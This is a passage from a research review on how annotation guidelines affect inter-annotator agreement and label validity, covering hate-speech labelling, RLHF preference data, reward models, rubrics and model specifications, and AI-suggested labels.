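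The true rates may be lower, because the researchers selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or evaluation. The figure for guidelines is especially uncertain because published material counted only if someone could repeat the annotation from it, and human coders often disagreed about whether that was possible. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech were not noticeably better documented overall than papers on other topics.

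At most 18.7% of the tasks have both published guidelines and a report of training. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether a high alpha came from clear rules, extra training or easy posts. Atil and colleagues, for example, describe their alpha of 0.56 for toxicity as in line with earlier datasets, which they list at 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64. But the datasets differ in their texts, definitions and annotators, so comparing their alphas doesn't show which guidelines were best.

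Even published details can get lost when later papers cite a result. Hakimi and colleagues cite Ross and colleagues as evidence that agreement on German hate speech is often low "even under detailed guidelines", but Ross and colleagues had tested only Twitter's short definition. Someone who compared only the agreement figures could easily mistake the study for evidence that detailed guidelines fail.

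### Visible features and inferences

Annotators in several of these projects agreed more about features they could find in the text than about what the text meant or might cause. The coders who recorded details from papers for Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit showed the same tendency, although their task was unrelated to hate speech.

| Material | More visible feature | Agreement | Judgment that needs more inference | Agreement |
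|---|---|---|---|---|
| German posts under EU law | Target and conduct | 0.52 to 0.70 | Punishable | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| German TikTok comments | Refers to immigrants | 0.57 to 0.59 | Portrays them negatively | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Texts in the TRuST dataset | Target group | 0.66 | Toxic | 0.56 |
| Papers in the audit | Agreement score | 0.90 | Guidelines complete enough to reuse | 0.33 |

The first row gives kappas and the others give alphas, so only comparisons within a row are useful. Even those are imperfect, since the labels differ in how common they are and how many options annotators had. A small check of 120 TikTok comments supports the pattern without relying on alpha. An independent expert agreed with the annotators' majority on whether a comment referred to immigrants in 91.7% of cases, and on whether it was negative in 88.3%.

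Several results don't fit. Coders in the audit had an alpha of just 0.45 for the total number of annotated items, although papers usually print that number. A paper may give one figure for everything the researchers collected and another for what people labelled, so the coders had to decide which one to record. Atil and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words that made a text toxic, and alpha was 0.55, no better than for toxicity itself. The words were visible, but choosing them required a judgment about what was toxic. (Only three annotators remained by then, and the calculation gave partial credit for overlapping choices, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.)

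Hou's experiment is a more important exception. Annotators who were given criteria had a higher kappa for how aggressive a tweet was than for whether it targeted someone, although severity should be harder to judge. A rare label explains much of the gap, but Hou had also turned severity into a score that annotators calculated from listed expressions.

Agreement therefore seems to depend less on a question's topic than on how much the guidelines leave annotators to infer. Annotators can easily agree on severity if they judge it by counting expressions, but they can struggle to agree on a printed number if they must work out which number to use. This also helps explain how Röttger and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 for hate speech as a whole, even on difficult tweets. Goldzycher and colleagues' kappa of 0.83 is a weaker exception, because their annotators were supposed to avoid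 difficult texts.

Incitement is harder to define by visible features because it depends on how an audience might react. Guidelines can list phrases that count as calls for violence, but two annotators considered the bomb comment acceptable without the video, despite its obvious reference to violence. Korre and colleagues' experts knew they were looking for incitement and had the full text of the law, but still had to guess who would read each tweet and what those readers might do.

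## Guidelines and agreement in preference annotation

In preference annotation, annotators compare or score a model's answers, and developers use the results to train or test a model. The annotators have a problem much like that of Korre and colleagues' legal experts, because they have to guess what the writer of a request wanted and can't ask. Both the guidance for this work and the reported levels of agreement have varied a great deal.

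### From choices to a reward model

In the simplest version, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the widely used Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that an annotator prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

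If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if A's score is 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices annotators made become more probable. The developers then have a language model answer new prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

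Disagreement among annotators affects the scores a reward model assigns. Suppose seven out of ten annotators prefer response A to response B. If the model trains on all ten choices, the best fit scores A 0.85 points above B, which corresponds to a 70% probability that an annotator prefers A. If the developers take a majority vote first, the training data records only that A won, and the fit keeps improving as the gap between the scores grows. Toxicity detection has the same difference between hard labels, which keep only the majority vote, and soft labels, which keep the split.

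### Two approaches from 2022

In early 2022, two developers of language models described how they had collected preferences, and they had given annotators very different amounts of guidance.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates did better if they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also had to write careful answers to sensitive prompts and state which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those who passed received training, detailed written instructions for each task, and access to a chat room where researchers answered their questions.

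The instructions for the final evaluations defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", and gave examples of each. When these criteria conflicted, annotators were usually to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They were to favor the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, they were to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Annotators still had to decide what counted as "much more" and "only slightly less".

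During training, the priorities were reversed, and annotators put helpfulness first. If a user asked for help with a crime, the same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels in the two phases, and both labels would be correct.

Ouyang and colleagues also stopped asking annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because judging this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

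Anthropic took a looser approach for its helpful-and-harmless data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the two terms "as they see fit". The crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic gave them some guidance, including that "lying isn't helpful", and set up a chat channel, mainly for crowdworkers to raise problems with pay or the task.

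Bai and colleagues looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They didn't select workers by how well they agreed with anyone else. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more strictly checked one.

### Why the agreement figures can't be compared

InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared summaries, shows why the difference should not be credited to OpenAI's instructions.

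| Project | Whose choices are compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% |
| Helpful-and-harmless data | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| Summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| Summaries | Researchers with each other, hardest comparisons | about 65% |
| Summaries | Researchers with each other, easiest comparisons | about 80% |
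| Summaries | Researchers with each other, after discussion | about 95% |

Ignoring ties, chance agreement between two options is about 50%, so 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 and 63% to 0.26. But the first figure compares annotators with each other, while the second compares crowdworkers with researchers, who may interpret "helpful" differently. The two figures also come from different sets of answers, and agreement can vary with difficulty. The researchers who compared summaries agreed 15 percentage points more often on the easiest comparisons than on the hardest, more than the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. Bai and colleagues suspect that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unusually hard, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

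The InstructGPT researchers hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test, and these annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened ones, so the figures don't show that screening helped. Perhaps the second group judged easier answers or worked under different priorities. Neither project had a group that judged the same answers without guidance, and OpenAI's instructions changed as the work went on.

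Annotators can also find instructions clear without agreeing on how to apply them. All 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do.

Disagreement also depends on how a project treats ties. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared annotators from the general public with annotators who had gone through several rounds of training. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs of answers, mostly about knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They favoured opposite answers in only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie where the other saw a difference. A rule about how large a difference must be to count might have removed many of these mismatches.

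### How often annotators diverge, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the separate judgments behind two datasets that developers had previously released only with combined labels:

- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing one answer or a tie and stating whether their preference was slight or significant.
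- **HelpSteer2** has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, and the researchers worked out preferences from the differences between scores.

A pair of answers counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one answer and at least one significantly preferred the other.

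Agreement was low in both datasets, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", a one-point disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as one between opposite ends. Disagreements over "slightly" and "significantly" therefore can't explain the low values on their own.

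The difference between the datasets is harder to interpret because MultiPref's annotators compared answers directly, HelpSteer2's scored them separately, and the prompts were different. The number of annotators also affects how often at least one of them dissents. If each annotator independently has an 85% chance of preferring the same answer, three annotators will split on 38% of pairs and four will split on 48%.

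To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. The last column of the table is an assessment of what guidelines could do about each cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What a guideline could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Set a preferred length |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Specify when to use lists and headings |
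| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% | List unsafe requests |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Specify when a model should attempt an answer |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Specify which requests to refuse |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Prescribe a style of refusal |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Set a default interpretation |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% | Set a default reader |
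| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Impose one taste |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Require annotators to check facts |

A guideline could settle disagreements from the first six causes by setting a rule. For example, one answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift was 356 words long and another was 53. A developer could tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer whenever both address the question. Some users would still want more detail, but a developer can choose a house style without knowing which users do.

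Guidelines can also settle whether annotators should prefer a refusal. For example, when a user asked what concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government, one model refused and another took up the idea. With a written rule about violence in fiction, annotators would know which answer to prefer.

Guidelines can't settle disagreements over unclear requests in the same way. For example, one user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The better answer depends on what the user was trying to do. Similarly, when a user asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, annotators don't know how much physics the user understands.

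A default can still produce agreement, as it could for the bomb comment. For example, OpenAI's instructions told annotators not to assume that "football" means American football. But users who don't fit a default about complexity would get worse answers. Asking users what they want, or storing that information, would solve more of the problem than another rule for annotators. Annotators also need facts to identify errors, but these are facts about the world rather than the user, and finding them takes time and expertise.

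Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from mistakes, since over 75% involved causes such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Their examples are evidence against the idea that dissent is mostly random noise, but they don't establish that the annotators held firm views about length. An annotator who isn't told how long an answer should be has to choose a standard, and the disagreement may disappear once the developer supplies one. The researchers analysed existing data and didn't test different instructions.

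The frequencies are also approximate. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, their alphas were 0.68 and 0.62, around Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. The causes also overlap, with frequencies adding up to about 160% in each dataset. A rule about length therefore wouldn't necessarily resolve every disagreement that involves length, because annotators may also disagree about the same pair's format.

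### Representing divided preferences

Ordinary reward models do not distinguish well between divided and shared preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's scores after combining the annotators' scores for each answer into one. Its predictions for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.34 when each answer had a strong supporter, and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. A language model trained on such predictions would get nearly as much reward for pleasing one side of a divided group as for pleasing everyone.

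Training on every annotator's judgment didn't solve this, because one score per answer can't show whether annotators all consider two answers equal or are split, with half strongly preferring one answer and half the other. In both cases, the best estimate is that the answers have the same score.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a distributional reward model, which predicts each answer's mean score and a variance that represents how much annotators' scores differ. The model uses these to calculate a distribution for the difference between the two answers' scores. A difference of less than 0.5 points in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted probability of each label close to the share of annotators who chose it.

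The table illustrates this with two invented pairs. Both have an average difference of zero, but the standard deviation of the difference is much larger for the second pair.

| Spread of the difference | Tie | Slight preference for A | Slight preference for B | Significant preference for A | Significant preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 17% | 23% | 23% |

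The researchers tested how well each model could identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences. They used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Random guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on combined labels scored 0.458 and the distributional model scored 0.615, about 0.16 higher. On HelpSteer2, another version of the distributional model, which predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5, scored 0.648, also about 0.16 higher than the ordinary models.

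The gain is substantial, but even the best detector would still rank a diverging pair below an agreed one about 35% of the time. The new models were no better at predicting which answer annotators preferred. On MultiPref, the distributional model was right 66.4% of the time and the ordinary one 66.3%.

Similar problems arise when developers use a language model as a judge. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were split between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

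A developer might settle the question with a policy of refusing whenever any annotator considers a request unsafe. A model that follows this policy consistently will lose many comparisons, because the judge applies a different standard. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test based on real users' requests. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and in all 21 WildBench's judge favoured the answer that complied. The researchers propose removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability.

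Removing such prompts makes a general test fairer, but the developer still needs a separate test of whether its model refuses the right requests.

### Rubrics and the selection of clear pairs

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. It makes a general word such as "helpful" more specific. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, used rubrics to build a test of how well reward models judge answers to legal tasks. Each task had a reference answer. The process had four steps:

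1. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric from the reference answer, the task's requirements and the relevant law.
2. An automatic system scored answers from about 30 language models. It used fixed rules for tasks with a checkable result, such as predicting a sentence, and a language model with the rubric for the rest.
3. The researchers selected pairs in which the better answer scored at least 10% higher and ranked in the top half, while leaving out pairs that were too easy.
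4. An annotator checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept it only if the annotator preferred the same answer as the automatic system.

This left 1,331 pairs. In a second check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% excluding ties. Huang and colleagues take this as support for their rubrics, but the last two steps would have raised agreement even if the rubrics had no effect.

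Suppose half of all candidate pairs are clear and half are close, and each annotator picks the automatic system's choice on 95% of the clear pairs but only 60% of the close ones. An annotator will then match the system on 77.5% of all pairs. If the researchers discard every pair on which a first annotator disagreed with the system, they will remove mostly close pairs. Clear pairs will make up 61% of the remainder, and a second annotator will match the system on 81% of it. If the researchers removed all the close pairs instead, the figure would be 95%. Both increases occur without any change to the annotators or rubrics.

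Selection is reasonable for a test that is supposed to have right answers, but it means the 79.2% can't be compared with agreement on ordinary requests, where developers can't discard the hard cases. Other preference datasets were also filtered. HelpSteer2's original release left out answers with high disagreement, Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons where the crowdworker's preference was weakest, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties.

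Legal tasks with reference answers are also unusually well suited to rubrics. When Huang and colleagues showed model judges the reference answer, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 86.9% to 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The answers supplied facts the judges might otherwise have lacked. Nobody can write an equivalent answer for the necklace question without knowing who will receive the gift.

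### Applying a behaviour specification

Some developers write behaviour specifications, often called model specs, that set out the principles their models should follow. These resemble very long annotation guidelines, so one can ask whether different people or models would apply them the same way.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examines the question through models' behaviour. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must put one value ahead of another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly.

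The researchers trace inconsistent behaviour to three faults in the specifications: principles that contradict each other, ambiguous wording, and too little detail to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Contradictions alone could account for many violations, because any answer that satisfies one principle breaks another. Better training wouldn't fix this, and somebody would have to decide which principle comes first, much as OpenAI did with helpfulness and harmlessness.

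Like Chakrabarti and colleagues' method of rewording a policy, this approach lets developers find weak passages without asking people to review every case. But it compares how models behave, not how annotators label cases while reading the specification. The models also differ in their training, and the researchers found that model families consistently favoured different values. Two models can therefore disagree about a scenario even if the specification is clear.

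*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to make their own choices, allows a more direct comparison, although its criteria aren't a developer's published specification. In the study, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, with an average of 5.2 assessments per answer. Their materials were as close as possible to those given to the language model acting as judge, OpenAI's o3. Alpha was only 0.320 between one person's score and the average of the others' scores, compared with 0.583 between o3's score and the average human score.

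Averages vary less than individual scores, so two crowdworkers would probably have agreed with each other even less. Sharing the same written materials was not enough to produce high agreement. However, each crowdworker assessed only about ten answers and had little chance to learn the criteria. The researchers mention limited knowledge or time as possible reasons, and when they inspected disagreements, they usually sided with o3. This suggests that o3 applied the criteria more as the researchers intended than the crowdworkers did, but it isn't independent evidence that o3 was right, since the researchers also designed the criteria.

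### What annotators' judgments are for

Whether 0.320 is a failure depends on what the crowdworkers were supposed to contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have when developers train a model on human preferences:

- **Extension:** annotators decide cases as the system's designers would if they had time. The designers can overrule any judgment they disagree with.
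- **Evidence:** annotators help the designers find something out. It may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community believes, such as whether most people would find an answer offensive.
- **Authority:** annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers would have chosen differently.

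Coyne argues that each role requires a different way of choosing, instructing and checking annotators. For extension, designers should choose people likely to judge as the designers would, and can test them against labels the designers assigned. For evidence about a fact, designers should look for expertise. For authority, they need a random or representative sample of the population. Agreement measures suit extension and evidence about facts, but not cases where annotators report or represent the views of a divided public.

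The roles also determine how much a guideline should settle:

| Role | Suitable question | What the guideline should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits our policy? | As many cases as possible |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this answer true? | What the question means and how to check, but not the result |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | What the question means |
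| Authority | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Which decisions belong to the annotators |

A detailed rule about refusals therefore helps annotators whose job is to apply the designers' judgment. But it would defeat the purpose of asking a representative panel when a model should refuse, because the panel would only repeat the designers' view.

Real projects can mix the roles. OpenAI screened annotators for agreement with its researchers, which fits the extension role, but told them to resolve borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive. Anthropic let crowdworkers use their own intuitions, then compared their choices with those of its researchers. About 20 prolific crowdworkers dominated that group, so it could hardly claim authority on behalf of the public. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that their method aligns a model with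 the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

Coyne mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the causes of divergence in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, designers could set rules for length and format, ask experts to identify errors, and consult a representative panel on contested refusals. Designers need separate judgments because a single overall preference doesn't show whether an annotator disliked an answer's length, found a mistake or thought the model should have refused.

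One objection is that annotators can't have real authority while the designers choose the questions and decide how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that organisations can delegate power and then not interfere, as governments do with independent agencies. This is possible in principle, but the designers must commit to accepting results they dislike, and Coyne notes that such consent is seldom explicit.

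Evidence about preferences and authority based on them both assume that annotators have preferences to express. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often don't. Drawing on decades of survey research, they describe three kinds of response that can pass for a settled preference:

- **A non-attitude:** the annotator has no opinion but gives an answer because the task requires one, such as a rating for a routine greeting.
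- **A constructed preference:** the annotator forms a view on the spot, and might have formed another if the wording or the order of the answers had been different.
- **A measurement artefact:** the response reflects a fault in the task. For example, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

They accept that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect real preferences. They are concerned about unfamiliar questions and questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also have changed some verdicts, so inconsistency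 may not account for all of the 18.6%. But they report that the inconsistency systematically pushed ratings in a particular direction, so adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't cancel it out.

Guidelines can address some of these problems. Defining "helpful" would make annotators less likely to interpret the word differently. Repeating the task can't detect these differences, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will seem consistent. Developers can also reduce the influence of wording and order by testing several versions of the task.

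A rule can't give annotators a preference they don't have. This doesn't matter if their job is to apply the designers' judgment, because following a rule requires no personal opinion. But if the developer wants to know what the public thinks, a detailed rule could make matters worse by producing consistent answers from people who had no opinion to report.

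## Whether agreement gained from guidelines makes labels better

Detailed guidelines can raise agreement a great deal, but Aroyo and Welty argued that they don't make the labels better. Researchers can't test this claim with agreement scores, which only compare annotators with each other. To find out whether the labels are valid, researchers need to compare them with something else, and the right comparison depends on what the labels are for.

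### A rule that everyone can follow

Suppose a platform wants to remove attacks on protected groups. To keep the task simple, its guidelines tell annotators to label a post hateful if it contains a slur from a list, and not hateful otherwise. Annotators only have to look for words, so they agree almost perfectly. The table shows how they would label 100 invented posts.

| Type of post | Number | Label under the slur rule | Does it attack a protected group? |
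|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an insult | 20 | Hateful | Yes |
| Slur reclaimed by a member of the group | 15 | Hateful | No |
| Threat against the group, with no slur | 15 | Not hateful | Yes |
| None of these | 50 | Not hateful | No |

The annotators' kappa with each other is close to 1, but their labels match the platform's aim on only 70 posts, a kappa of 0.34. Suppose a second team has the vaguer instruction to label attacks on protected groups. Each member has an 85% chance of labelling any post correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two of them will agree on about 75% of posts, a kappa of only 0.47. But a majority vote of three will be right about 94% of the time, so the platform would get better labels from this team even though its members agree less.

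Low agreement is still a problem for a platform with one policy. When two annotators give a post different labels, at least one has misapplied the policy, so the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, pairs of annotators with the short definition disagreed 27.5% of the time. If each post had one right label, those annotators were wrong at least about 14% of the time on average. With detailed guidelines, the minimum falls to 3%. The true error rate could be much higher. The annotators who follow the slur rule, for example, hardly ever disagree but mislabel 30% of posts.

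Real projects also give up some validity for consistency. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, had three annotators record which components each of 493 definitions contained. Annotators could mark the component "harm" if a definition used "harmful" or "harmed", but not if it used "hurt", although the researchers accepted that "harm" and "hurt" can be synonyms in this context. Annotators therefore didn't have to decide which words were synonyms, but the rule made some definitions with the same meaning look different.

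Whether the slur rule produces valid labels depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure violations of a platform policy that bans listed slurs in every context and nothing else, all 100 labels are correct, even if the policy is unwise. If they are meant to identify what readers experience as harmful, the rule mislabels both the reclaimed slurs and the threats.

Readers also differ in what they experience as harmful. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, while people who were more concerned about the harm of hate speech rated them as more offensive. Researchers who want to measure experienced harm therefore have to specify whose experience they are measuring.

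### Telling annotators about dialect

Instructions can change which posts annotators call offensive, whether or not they change agreement. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied this with African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. Some of its everyday expressions look abusive to outsiders. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic.

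The bias also appeared in annotated data. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive". A program that Sap and colleagues trained on this dataset wrongly classified 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

For their experiment, the researchers took 1,351 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and a similar one. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet under each of three conditions, with different people in each condition:

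- **Control:** 110 people saw only the tweet.
- **Dialect:** 143 people also saw which dialect a program had detected.
- **Race:** 81 people also saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect.

Everyone answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

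| Condition | Offensive to me | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

When "maybe" counts as half a "yes", both kinds of information significantly reduced how often people thought a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about race significantly reduced how often they were offended themselves.

However, the instructions in both conditions also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and gave two examples from African American English. The instructions about race added labelled examples, including a tweet by a Black author that was marked as not toxic although it contained a reclaimed slur. This amounts to a short guideline with a rule and worked examples, so the experiment can't show how much difference the dialect or race label would have made alone.

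The experiment also can't show whether the instructions raised agreement, because the researchers calculated agreement only for the study as a whole. Pairs of annotators agreed on 76% of answers about offence to anyone (kappa 0.48) and 74% of answers about offence to themselves (kappa 0.30). The experiment is evidence that instructions change labels, which is different from raising agreement.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) treats the change as a correction of labels that were wrong without the extra information. That is plausible for many of these tweets, since linguists have described such expressions as inoffensive among speakers of the dialect. But the experiment had no independent standard, and about three quarters of the annotators identified as white. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' answers may have been influenced by a wish not to seem prejudiced.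 If so, some annotators might have excused real abuse because the author seemed to be Black. Researchers could test this by asking speakers of the dialect to judge a mix of harmless and abusive tweets.

### Copying the examples

Worked examples can influence annotators in ways guideline writers didn't intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them collections of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple pattern of words, and so did about 61% of what the crowdworkers wrote.

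In one task, crowdworkers wrote questions about how long events last. All three examples they were given used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions in the test set, though people can also ask about duration with phrases like "For how much time" or "What is the duration of".

A small test supports the idea that the examples caused this. The researchers collected questions from ten participants, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about duration with examples and 38% without. In a second task, the figures for "What is the name" were 32% and 8%.

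Hate speech annotators choose labels instead of writing questions, so the evidence applies to them only by analogy. But if every hateful example in a manual contains a slur, annotators could learn to look for slurs even though the definition also covers threats. They would then agree closely because they were following an unwritten rule much like the invented one about slurs.

Testing a program on more labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the test labels would contain it too. Parmar and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of questions about numbers. A model trained only on questions with the common pattern had an F1 score of 76% on other questions with that pattern and 32% on questions without it. A test set made up mostly of questions with the pattern would make the model look much better at the task than it was.

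The researchers recommend giving each annotator a different random selection from a large, varied pool of examples. For hate speech guidelines, this could lower agreement, because people who see different examples may interpret the same rule differently. Such a drop would be useful to know about, since it would mean that the earlier agreement came partly from the shared examples rather than the rule.

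### Recording facts or judging violations

The form of the question can also change the labels. As described earlier, Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations when participants recorded features than when they judged violations directly. Twenty people labelled each item by each method. The labels differed significantly for 3.5% of online comments and 37.8% of meals. The share was 63% among meals on which at least 20% of the people recording features had dissented.

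The researchers tested two other explanations for the gap. People who judged violations knew the rule's purpose, so a third group recorded features with that purpose in mind, for example that a meal should be "healthy and wholesome". Their labels still differed from those of people who judged violations. For comments, adding the purpose increased the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. Whether people gave their verdict before or after recording the features made no significant difference.

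Because of this gap, programs trained on recorded features were less accurate and more likely to predict a violation where people judging the rule had seen none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the training data.

The direct judgments count as correct in these results because Balagopalan and colleagues think an automated system should reproduce the judgments people would make. A platform could reasonably take the opposite view. If its policy prohibits obscene language, a moderator who notices an obscenity but lets the comment pass is not applying the policy. Either method could produce high agreement, so agreement can't show which is right. Guideline writers have to decide whether annotators may give people the benefit of the doubt, and state that decision in the guidelines.

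### Labels suggested by a language model

Some projects give annotators a suggested label for each item as well as a guideline. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of suggestions from a language model. The task was to identify themes in conversations about community life, so the results may not carry over exactly to hate speech. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, and chose from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.

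When annotators worked unaided, 40% of the labels chosen by at least three of the five matched GPT-4's suggestions. When they saw the suggestions, 81% to 87% matched, depending on how the interface displayed them. If a label counted only when all five annotators chose it, the match fell to 8% without suggestions and 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. Annotators relied heavily on the suggestions even when they knew these came from AI.

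Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Annotators who saw suggestions failed the comprehension questions about as often as those who didn't, and they took no less time. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal reasons for getting vaccinated. With suggestions, annotators found it in 19, which tied it for second. GPT-4 also appeared much better at the task when the researchers scored it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced, with an average F1 score of 0.79 instead of 0.47.

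The unaided labels may have been wrong, since agreement on this task was low to moderate, and GPT-4's suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed. But misleading suggestions would raise agreement too, so agreement can rise even as the final labels get worse.

Suppose each item has two possible answers, one of which is right. Five annotators are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then see suggestions that are also right 70% of the time, and each copies the suggestion 60% of the time.

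| | Each annotator is right | Two annotators agree | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| With suggestions | 70% | 73% | 73% |

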